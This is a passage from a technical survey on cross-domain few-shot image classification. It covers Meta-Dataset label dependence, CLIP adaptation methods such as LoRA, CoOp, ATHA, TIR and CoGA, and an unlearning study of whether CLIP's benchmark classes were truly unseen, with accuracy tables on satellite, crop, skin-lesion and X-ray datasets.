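| ImageNet | 44.12 | 26.40 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Omniglot | 53.40 | 36.83 | 16.6 | 15.7 |
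| Fungi | 35.27 | 18.11 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| COCO | 35.63 | 18.19 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Quick Draw | 49.58 | 31.04 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Aircraft | 45.29 | 24.15 | 21.1 | 11.9 |
| Textures | 61.78 | 39.63 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Birds | 63.59 | 41.08 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| Traffic Signs | 46.08 | 22.03 | 24.1 | 27.2 |
| Flowers | 78.09 | 47.98 | 30.1 | 29.3 |

With ImageNet as the source, only the ImageNet test involves no change of domain. Its loss of 17.7 points is larger than the losses on Omniglot, fungi and COCO, and only 3.4 points below the average of the nine other datasets. Adding aircraft to the training data cut the loss on aircraft from 21.1 to 11.9 points, as expected from the conclusion. But adding Quick Draw raised the loss on sketches, and the loss on Omniglot barely changed.

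Most of the dependence on labels in Meta-Dataset probably comes from its large and often fine-grained tasks. On Omniglot, for example, accuracy without labels was 98.1% on 20 characters drawn at random. It fell to 66.25% in Meta-Dataset, where all the characters in a task come from one alphabet, even after training on other Omniglot characters.

The drop in accuracy from hiding the labels is also an unreliable measure of how much a task requires learning. It is small when the features separate the classes perfectly and when they barely separate them. Prototypical Networks trained on miniImageNet are only about 4 points above guessing on chest X-rays, so hiding the labels could lower their accuracy by no more than that. By this measure, labels would matter less for X-rays than for miniImageNet.

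A learner can also need the labels without needing to adapt its network. The labelled scores in both tables come from Prototypical Networks, which only average feature vectors. A cross-domain benchmark thus tests more than the ability to name ready-made groups, but a learner can do well on it by using the labels with fixed features, as the MIV-head does.

### Later versions of the two tests

Lowe (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, later clustered unfamiliar datasets using much stronger networks trained only on ImageNet. Networks trained with labels formed better clusters on images similar to ImageNet's, while networks trained without labels did better on very different ones. Training the latter networks further with ImageNet's labels improved their clusters on similar images, but made their clusters on very different images worse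 than those of either original kind.

*Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) presents TURTLE, which uses CLIP's features to classify whole datasets without labels. On CIFAR-10, food photographs and flowers, it came close to a linear classifier trained on all the labels. Across datasets, the accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.87, so unlabelled classification works best where the features already suit the task. CLIP's training data may have included many of these classes.

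Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can receive the support set in a prompt. Their weights do not change, so freezing layers cannot show whether they learn from the examples. The test is instead whether their answers depend on the examples. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) separates tasks that are well defined without examples, such as captioning, from tasks that are not, such as recognising objects under invented category names. Huang and colleagues' two puzzles differ in a similar way. When a task is well defined without examples, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned from them.

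Evidence from tasks of that kind suggests that current models use examples only partly. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven models on three captioning benchmarks. Models trained on text interleaved with images used prompts better, but did not necessarily combine the visual and textual information in the examples effectively. Training models to follow instructions could make them rely less on the examples.

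*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) says it is still contested whether these models learn from example images at all. It cites studies that attribute the gains to text, prompt format or shortcuts, such as copying a label or choosing the most common one. In a balanced 5-way support set, choosing the most common label would do no better than guessing. Copying the label of the most similar image is less clearly a shortcut, because Matching Networks classify in much the same way.

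## Models pre-trained on web-scale data and what counts as a new domain for them

CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images, but its developers have not published the list, so no one can check whether a test class is new to it. For a learner trained on miniImageNet, anyone can check that a bird species or an X-ray finding is new, because the 64 base classes are known. When researchers tried to remove what CLIP knew about the test classes, its few-shot accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than 50 percentage points. CLIP now exceeds 90% accuracy on satellite images and crop diseases with five labelled images per class, but stays below 28% on chest X-rays, no better than a small network trained on miniImageNet.

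### Classifying from class names

CLIP has an image encoder *f*, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Pre-training adjusts both so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions.

To classify an image, the user writes one sentence per class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. If $t_k$ is the text vector for class *k*, the probability of that class is

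$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f(x),t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(f(x),t_j)/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.01.$$

Suppose a photograph of a leaf has cosine similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 with the sentences for apple scab, black rot and a healthy apple leaf. Dividing by 0.01 gives 26, 24 and 22, and the softmax gives apple scab a probability of 87%. Without the division, the three probabilities would all lie between 32% and 35%.

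This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images. The text vectors play the same role as the prototypes in Prototypical Networks, but they are computed from class names instead of support images. CLIP therefore starts every few-shot task with a working classifier, so its few-shot accuracy should be compared with its zero-shot accuracy as well as with the 20% expected from guessing.

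Zero-shot accuracy depends on the wording of the text for each class. In the 5-way tests of *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, replacing a plain sentence for each class with a description of what the class looks like raised accuracy from 40.9% to 61.9% on crop diseases and from 54.9% to 63.0% on satellite images. On skin lesions and X-rays, the descriptions lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

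### Adding a few labelled examples

Prompt learning trains part of the input and leaves both encoders unchanged. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a short sequence of trained vectors, and MaPLe trains such vectors for the image encoder too. Adapter methods modify the encoders' output. CLIP-Adapter passes the features through a small trained module, and TaskRes adds a trained correction to each class's text vector.

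Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the weights inside the encoders. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted matrix is

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where *W* stays frozen and only *B* and *A* train. In the version of CLIP that most of these studies use, ViT-B/16, an attention matrix has 768 × 768 weights, or 589,824. With a rank of 16, *B* has 768 × 16 weights and *A* has 16 × 768, a total of 24,576, about 4% as many. The text vectors still serve as the classifier, and training on the support set moves the image vectors towards the right ones. The program discards the update after each task.

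Yi, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving CLIP Adaptation by Breaking Tail Alignment* that LoRA averages 66.0% on the four BSCD-FSL targets in 5-way 5-shot tasks, compared with 65.5% for MaPLe and 60.3% for CoOp. All three methods are source-free, meaning they use only the pre-trained weights and the support set.

### Why the base classes cannot be listed

In cross-domain few-shot learning, the source and target data must share no classes. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, point out that researchers can guarantee this only when they control the training data. The usual test datasets, such as those of car models and bird species, have been widely used for years, and Kravets and colleagues consider it almost certain that CLIP's training data include images and captions matching the classes in these datasets. They call tests on such classes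 "partially transductive", which here refers to the overlap between training and test classes, not to a method that uses the query images together.

The same problem arose earlier on a smaller scale, when researchers began to pre-train on external data. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined three standard steps: pre-training on such data, meta-training with Prototypical Networks and fine-tuning on the support set. Stronger pre-training left little room for improvement on miniImageNet. For example, a transformer by Zou, Ma and colleagues reached about 93% on 1-shot tasks, about twice the score of MAML's four-layer network, but it was pre-trained on ImageNet images that included miniImageNet's 20 novel classes.

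### Making CLIP forget the test classes

Retraining CLIP without the test classes is not feasible, so Kravets and colleagues tried to remove them from the finished model. For each weight $\theta_i$, their program estimates how much the weight matters for the dataset to forget, $F_{f,i}$, and for a few datasets to retain, $F_{r,i}$. The estimate is the average squared gradient of the classification loss with respect to that weight. The program then shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the dataset to forget:

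$$\theta_i\leftarrow\beta_i\theta_i\ \text{ if }\ F_{f,i}>\alpha F_{r,i},\qquad \beta_i=\min\Big(\frac{\lambda F_{r,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\Big).$$

All other weights stay as they are. The constant α sets how selective the method is, and λ sets how strongly it shrinks weights. For example, with α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with an importance of 0.50 for the forgotten dataset and 0.02 for the retained ones passes the test, since 0.50 is greater than 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. The program multiplies it by 0.02/0.50, or 0.04.

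Kravets and colleagues did this separately for seven datasets: dogs, cars, flowers, aircraft, birds, human actions and a mixed set of objects. Accuracy on five other datasets, which the procedure never used, fell by only about 0.6 to 3 points. Another method, SalUn, removed the target classes completely but lowered accuracy elsewhere by 36 points.

They then tested 13 published few-shot methods and their own, SEPRES, on the original and the altered models. The models had to choose among all the classes in a dataset, about 100 to 200 rather than 5, given 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images of each class. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven datasets and, for the few-shot methods, over the five support sizes.

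| Method | Original CLIP | After unlearning | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.3 | 3.5 | 58.8 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 74.99 | 19.20 | 55.8 |
| CoOp | 71.47 | 15.36 | 56.1 |
| MaPLe | 69.46 | 7.33 | 62.1 |
| TaskRes | 65.27 | 9.42 | 55.9 |
| Average of the 13 published methods | 70.6 | 12.7 | 57.9 |
| SEPRES | 75.39 | 56.43 | 19.0 |

The 13 published methods lose an average of 58 percentage points. The abstract gives this loss as 55%, but that figure is also in percentage points and matches the average over all 14 methods, including SEPRES.

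The paper reports zero-shot accuracy after unlearning as 0.035, a fraction equal to 3.5%, although the few-shot results beside it are in percent. The difference in units is clear from the most severe version of the experiment, where zero-shot accuracy on the 200 bird species is 0.005 and several few-shot methods score 0.500% on the same dataset. Both equal one in 200. An accuracy of 3.5% is about four times that of guessing and gives no evidence that unlearning damaged the model. If the figure were 0.035%, it would be far below the 0.5% to 1% expected from guessing, which would mean that the model systematically avoids the right answer, a sign of damage and not just of missing knowledge.

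### Whether unlearning is the same as never having seen a class

To check the procedure, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on ImageNet, using class names in place of captions. For some models, they left all dogs, all birds or all vehicles out of the training data. They trained another on everything and then removed one of these groups by unlearning. If unlearning works, the two kinds of model should behave alike. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the missing groups.

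| Method | Trained without the group | Trained on all, then unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 published methods | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| SEPRES | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| SEPRES on birds, 16 images per class | 28.6 | 56.4 |

The 13 published methods score about the same on the unlearned model as on the model that never saw birds, which Kravets and colleagues take as validation. But most of these scores are so low that large differences between the models could hardly show. SEPRES scores higher on both models and is much more accurate on the unlearned one. With 16 images of each bird, it gets twice as many answers right on that model as on the other, so some knowledge of the birds must have survived unlearning.

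Zero-shot accuracy differs in the opposite direction: the unlearned models scored 4.3% on dogs, 4.3% on birds and 5.4% on vehicles, while the models trained without those groups scored 6.0%, 8.2% and 7.0%. Unlearning therefore seems to leave a weaker link between names and images than leaving the groups out of training does, but it keeps some of the features that separate the classes.

This would explain why SEPRES recovers and most other methods do not. Methods such as CoOp depend heavily on the text encoder for their class vectors. SEPRES trains prompts inside both encoders and adds a trained correction to each class's text vector, so it can move the classifier away from a class name that no longer works. Neither part is enough alone. SEP, the prompt method SEPRES builds on, averages 21.5% after unlearning, and TaskRes, which trains only the correction, averages 9.4%. TaskRes improved to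 12.6% when a stronger version of the unlearning procedure also removed a quarter of CLIP's general knowledge, so its accuracy evidently depends on how the procedure alters the model as well as on how much the model knows.

The loss of 55 to 58 points is thus a poor estimate of how CLIP would do on a truly new class, such as an emerging disease. On benchmarks of this kind, most of a few-shot CLIP score comes from pre-training. The original model averages 62.3% on the seven datasets before it sees a labelled image, and the 13 published methods average 65.1% with one image per class, less than three points more.

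### Satellite images, crops, skin lesions and X-rays

The seven datasets all consist of photographs or video frames labelled with everyday names. The BSCD-FSL datasets test CLIP on images that were probably rarer in its pre-training data. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* reports zero-shot accuracy and accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning on the same episodes. CoGA (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Intervene or Trust CLIP?*) has the highest 2026 averages for ViT-B/16. The last column shows SRasP (Li, Fang and Xue), which uses a ResNet-10 pre-trained on miniImageNet and fine-tuned on the support set. All figures are 5-way accuracy in percent.

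| Target | Zero-shot CLIP | LoRA, 1-shot | LoRA, 5-shot | CoGA, 1-shot | CoGA, 5-shot | SRasP, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 40.90 | 82.48 | 94.80 | 87.78 | 97.42 | 96.80 |
| EuroSAT | 54.85 | 82.19 | 92.74 | 85.29 | 93.56 | 92.03 |
| ISIC | 27.24 | 35.43 | 50.55 | 42.49 | 58.01 | 55.90 |
| ChestX | 21.93 | 21.50 | 23.06 | 22.67 | 26.86 | 27.86 |
| Average | 36.2 | 55.4 | 65.3 | 59.6 | 69.0 | 68.1 |

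Five labelled images per class raise LoRA's accuracy by 54 points on crops, 38 on satellite images and 23 on skin lesions, but by only about one point on X-rays. With one X-ray per class, LoRA scores slightly below zero-shot CLIP, which is barely better than guessing.

CLIP's larger training set improves accuracy surprisingly little here. In 5-shot tasks, CoGA's average accuracy is less than one point above that of a much smaller network trained on 38,400 photographs, and the smaller network does better on X-rays. The two results come from different papers and different episodes, so a direct comparison could reverse their order. ReCIT, a 2025 method for a transformer pre-trained without captions, also outperforms CLIP on X-rays, reaching 28.88% in 5-shot tasks.

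A stronger CLIP-style model improves accuracy on some targets. With PE-Core, a newer model of this kind, CoGA reaches 46.3% on skin lesions and 90.5% on satellite images in 1-shot tasks, but still only 23.2% on X-rays. This fits Oh and colleagues' finding that the X-ray task itself is hard, even for a network trained on X-rays.

Differences of a point or two between recent methods are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues reran two earlier methods, ATHA and TIR, on the same episodes as CoGA. ATHA averaged 55.52% in 1-shot tasks, compared with 58.35% in its own paper, and TIR averaged 56.74%, compared with 58.20%. CoGA's average is 2.8 points above TIR's rerun but only 1.2 points above ATHA's published average. On 1-shot X-rays, ATHA and TIR have published accuracies of 24.00% and 23.98%, both above CoGA's 22.67%, but both scored below 22% in the reruns.

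Class descriptions also affect the comparison, since CoGA uses three short descriptions per class and plain LoRA uses only the class names. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* measured how much descriptions improve accuracy before and after LoRA trains on the support set. On crops, the gain shrank from 21.5 points before training to 0.7 after it in 5-shot tasks, because the labelled images taught the model most of what the descriptions had supplied. After training, descriptions raised accuracy by 3.1 points on skin lesions, where they had lowered it slightly before, and by 1.5 points on X-rays.

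The content of the descriptions matters, not just their length. Assigning each description to the wrong class clearly lowered accuracy on crops, satellite images and skin lesions. With five images per class, however, the model still learned surprisingly well from the wrong descriptions. With the labels, the image encoder can learn to match nearly any set of class vectors. Methods that use descriptions also have more information about the target classes than the support images and class names provide.

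### What goes wrong when CLIP trains on a few images

ATHA and TIR both compare the vector of each image patch in the transformer with the text vector of every class.

Yi and colleagues propose that training forces the wrong image patches to match the text. Some patches, such as background, resemble none of the class names, so if training on 25 images pulls them towards the names, the model can only memorise them. In each block of the image encoder, their method, ATHA, subtracts a multiple of a class's text vector from the 10% of patches least similar to any class. It adds a multiple of the nearest class's text vector to the 10% most similar. ATHA learns these multiples from the support set along with the LoRA weights.

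In 5-shot tasks, pushing the dissimilar patches away raised average accuracy on the four targets from 65.99% to 67.45%, and strengthening the similar patches as well raised it to 68.53%. Accuracy rose most on skin lesions, from 51.10% to 56.42%. In an ablation, extra loss terms used for the same purpose raised accuracy by less than one point.

The evidence that the gain comes from less memorising is weaker. Yi and colleagues show that fine-tuning makes target features less similar to source features, as measured by CKA, and that ATHA restores some of the similarity. But adapting to a new domain should lower this similarity, and they have no independent standard for when it has fallen too far. In the attention experiments of Zou, Ma and colleagues, the features most similar to the source gave the lowest accuracy.

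TIR, from *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, targets patches that match every class. For each class, TIR selects the 30% of patches most similar to the class name, then counts how many classes selected each patch. In a 5-way task, a patch that all five classes select doesn't help identify the right class. Fine-tuning on the target domain made the vectors of these patches much longer in the deeper blocks, which gives them more influence. A model trained on five classes also treated these patches as similar to two classes it had not trained on. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning takes a shortcut by storing general information about the domain in these patches, and neglects patches that distinguish the classes.

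After the eighth and tenth blocks, TIR multiplies each patch's vector by

$$w=1-0.5\,(n-3),$$

where *n* is the number of classes that selected it. Patches that no class selected keep a weight of 1. A patch selected by one class gets a weight of 2, and a patch selected by all five gets 0, which removes it. In 5-shot tasks, reducing the shared patches alone gave an average of 67.66%, enlarging the class-specific ones gave 67.23%, and doing both gave 68.44%.

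The two explanations conflict on some patches. The text vectors of similar classes lie close together, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on skin lesions and X-rays when they come from CoGA's descriptions. A patch that is very similar to one class name is therefore likely to be similar to all of them, and ATHA would strengthen many of the patches that TIR removes. Yet their papers report almost the same average accuracy, 68.53% and 68.44%.

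Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, trace the problem to the text encoder. Removing one of its middle layers could raise 1-shot accuracy on the four targets. Adding that layer's output to the final text vector gave slightly higher accuracy than removing the layer, 56.7% compared with 56.3%. The layer therefore holds useful information that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unused.

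To find out why removing a text layer can raise accuracy, the paper that introduced VtT compared ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes in other visual styles. Removing a layer never helped on ImageNet but did on ImageNet-R, so the cause must be the change in the images, not the class names. The best layer to remove differed between targets, and removing the wrong one lowered average accuracy to 50.7%. VtT avoids the choice by training the image encoder to draw on all the text layers, and it averages 58.2% in 1-shot tasks.

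That is within 0.2 points of the published 1-shot averages of ATHA and TIR. The three fixes produce about the same gain over plain LoRA, so accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right. All three may work partly by making it harder for the model to overfit a few images.

### Deciding when to rely on the original model

The repairs are the same for every target, although CLIP learned much more about some targets than others in pre-training. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues trained CLIP in two ways on 200 episodes from each BSCD-FSL target. The first used a version of TIR's reweighting and a doubled learning rate. The second used no reweighting and averaged the trained model's predictions with the original model's. They then sorted the episodes by how many support images the original CLIP classified correctly from the class names.

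In 1-shot tasks, reweighting gained 0.72 points where accuracy was below 50% but lost 1.31 points where it was 50% or higher. With five images per class, reweighting gained 0.98 points in the tasks below 50% and made no clear difference in the rest.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the ideal vector for a class is μ. The average of *K* support images estimates μ with an expected squared error *v*, which shrinks as 1/*K*. The text vector has no such random error, but it lies at a fixed distance δ from μ. A learner that gives the text vector a weight of γ and the support average a weight of 1 − γ has an expected squared error of

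$$R(\gamma)=(1-\gamma)^2v+\gamma^2\delta^2.$$

Let $\gamma_o$ be the smaller weight that the text vector gets with reweighting, and $\gamma_c$ the larger weight without it. Setting $R(\gamma_o)<R(\gamma_c)$ and dividing both sides by $\gamma_c-\gamma_o$ shows that reweighting has the lower error when

$$\delta^2>\frac{2-\gamma_o-\gamma_c}{\gamma_o+\gamma_c}\,v.$$

For example, let $\gamma_o=0$, $\gamma_c=0.5$ and δ² = 8, so the fraction equals 3. With one image per class and *v* = 10, the threshold is 30, and keeping the text vector reduces the error from 10 to 4.5. With five images, *v* falls to 2 and the threshold to 6, and dropping the text vector reduces the error from 2.5 to 2.

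No one can observe δ directly, so CoGA estimates from the support set whether δ is large. Before training, the original CLIP uses the class descriptions to classify several altered copies of each support image. CoGA then computes CLIP's accuracy and its margin, the average similarity to the right class minus the similarity to the closest wrong class. If accuracy is below 50% and the margin is negative, CoGA trains with reweighting. Otherwise it trains without reweighting and averages in the original prediction. The rule uses no query labels and adds no trainable weights.

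On the BSCD-FSL targets, CoGA's choice of whether to reweight for each task matters little. In 5-shot tasks, CoGA averages 68.96%, and always reweighting averages 68.95%. In 1-shot tasks, CoGA gains about half a point over always or never reweighting. A random switch that reweights as often as CoGA does on each target comes within 0.1 points of CoGA in both settings. The rule therefore mostly distinguishes between domains and adds little information about individual tasks.

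Most of CoGA's lead comes from its other parts. In 1-shot tasks, adding descriptions raised average accuracy from 57.49% to 59.16%. In 5-shot tasks, taking new random crops of the support images at every training step raised average accuracy from 67.44% to 68.28%. The crops also account for most of the gain on X-rays.

Whether to reweight matters more on datasets where CLIP already does well. On five more datasets, average 1-shot accuracy was 62.06% with reweighting every time, 67.81% with no reweighting, and 68.96% with CoGA. The next table lists all nine targets by the share of support images that the original CLIP classifies correctly. The other columns show the average of 1-shot and 5-shot accuracy, in percent. The figures for the five additional datasets come from only 100 episodes per dataset at each support size.

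| Target | Original CLIP on the support set | LoRA | CoGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 82 | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft models | 80 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| PlantDoc (plants photographed in the field) | 75 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| EuroSAT | 62 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| CropDiseases | 62 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| ISIC | 30 | 43.2 | 50.3 |
| Kvasir (endoscopy) | 24 | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| APTOS (retina photographs) | 21 | 41.1 | 44.3 |
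| ChestX | 21 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

What counts as a new domain is different for CLIP than for a network trained on miniImageNet. CLIP classifies most satellite images correctly from the class names alone, even though they lack the perspective of ordinary photographs. Class names work poorly for medical images, and about equally poorly for endoscopy images and chest X-rays. After a few labelled examples, however, CLIP's accuracy is 49 points higher on endoscopy images than on chest X-rays. Its image features already separate many of the endoscopy classes, even though the class names do not match those features. For chest X-rays, its features show hardly any such separation, even with a few labelled examples.
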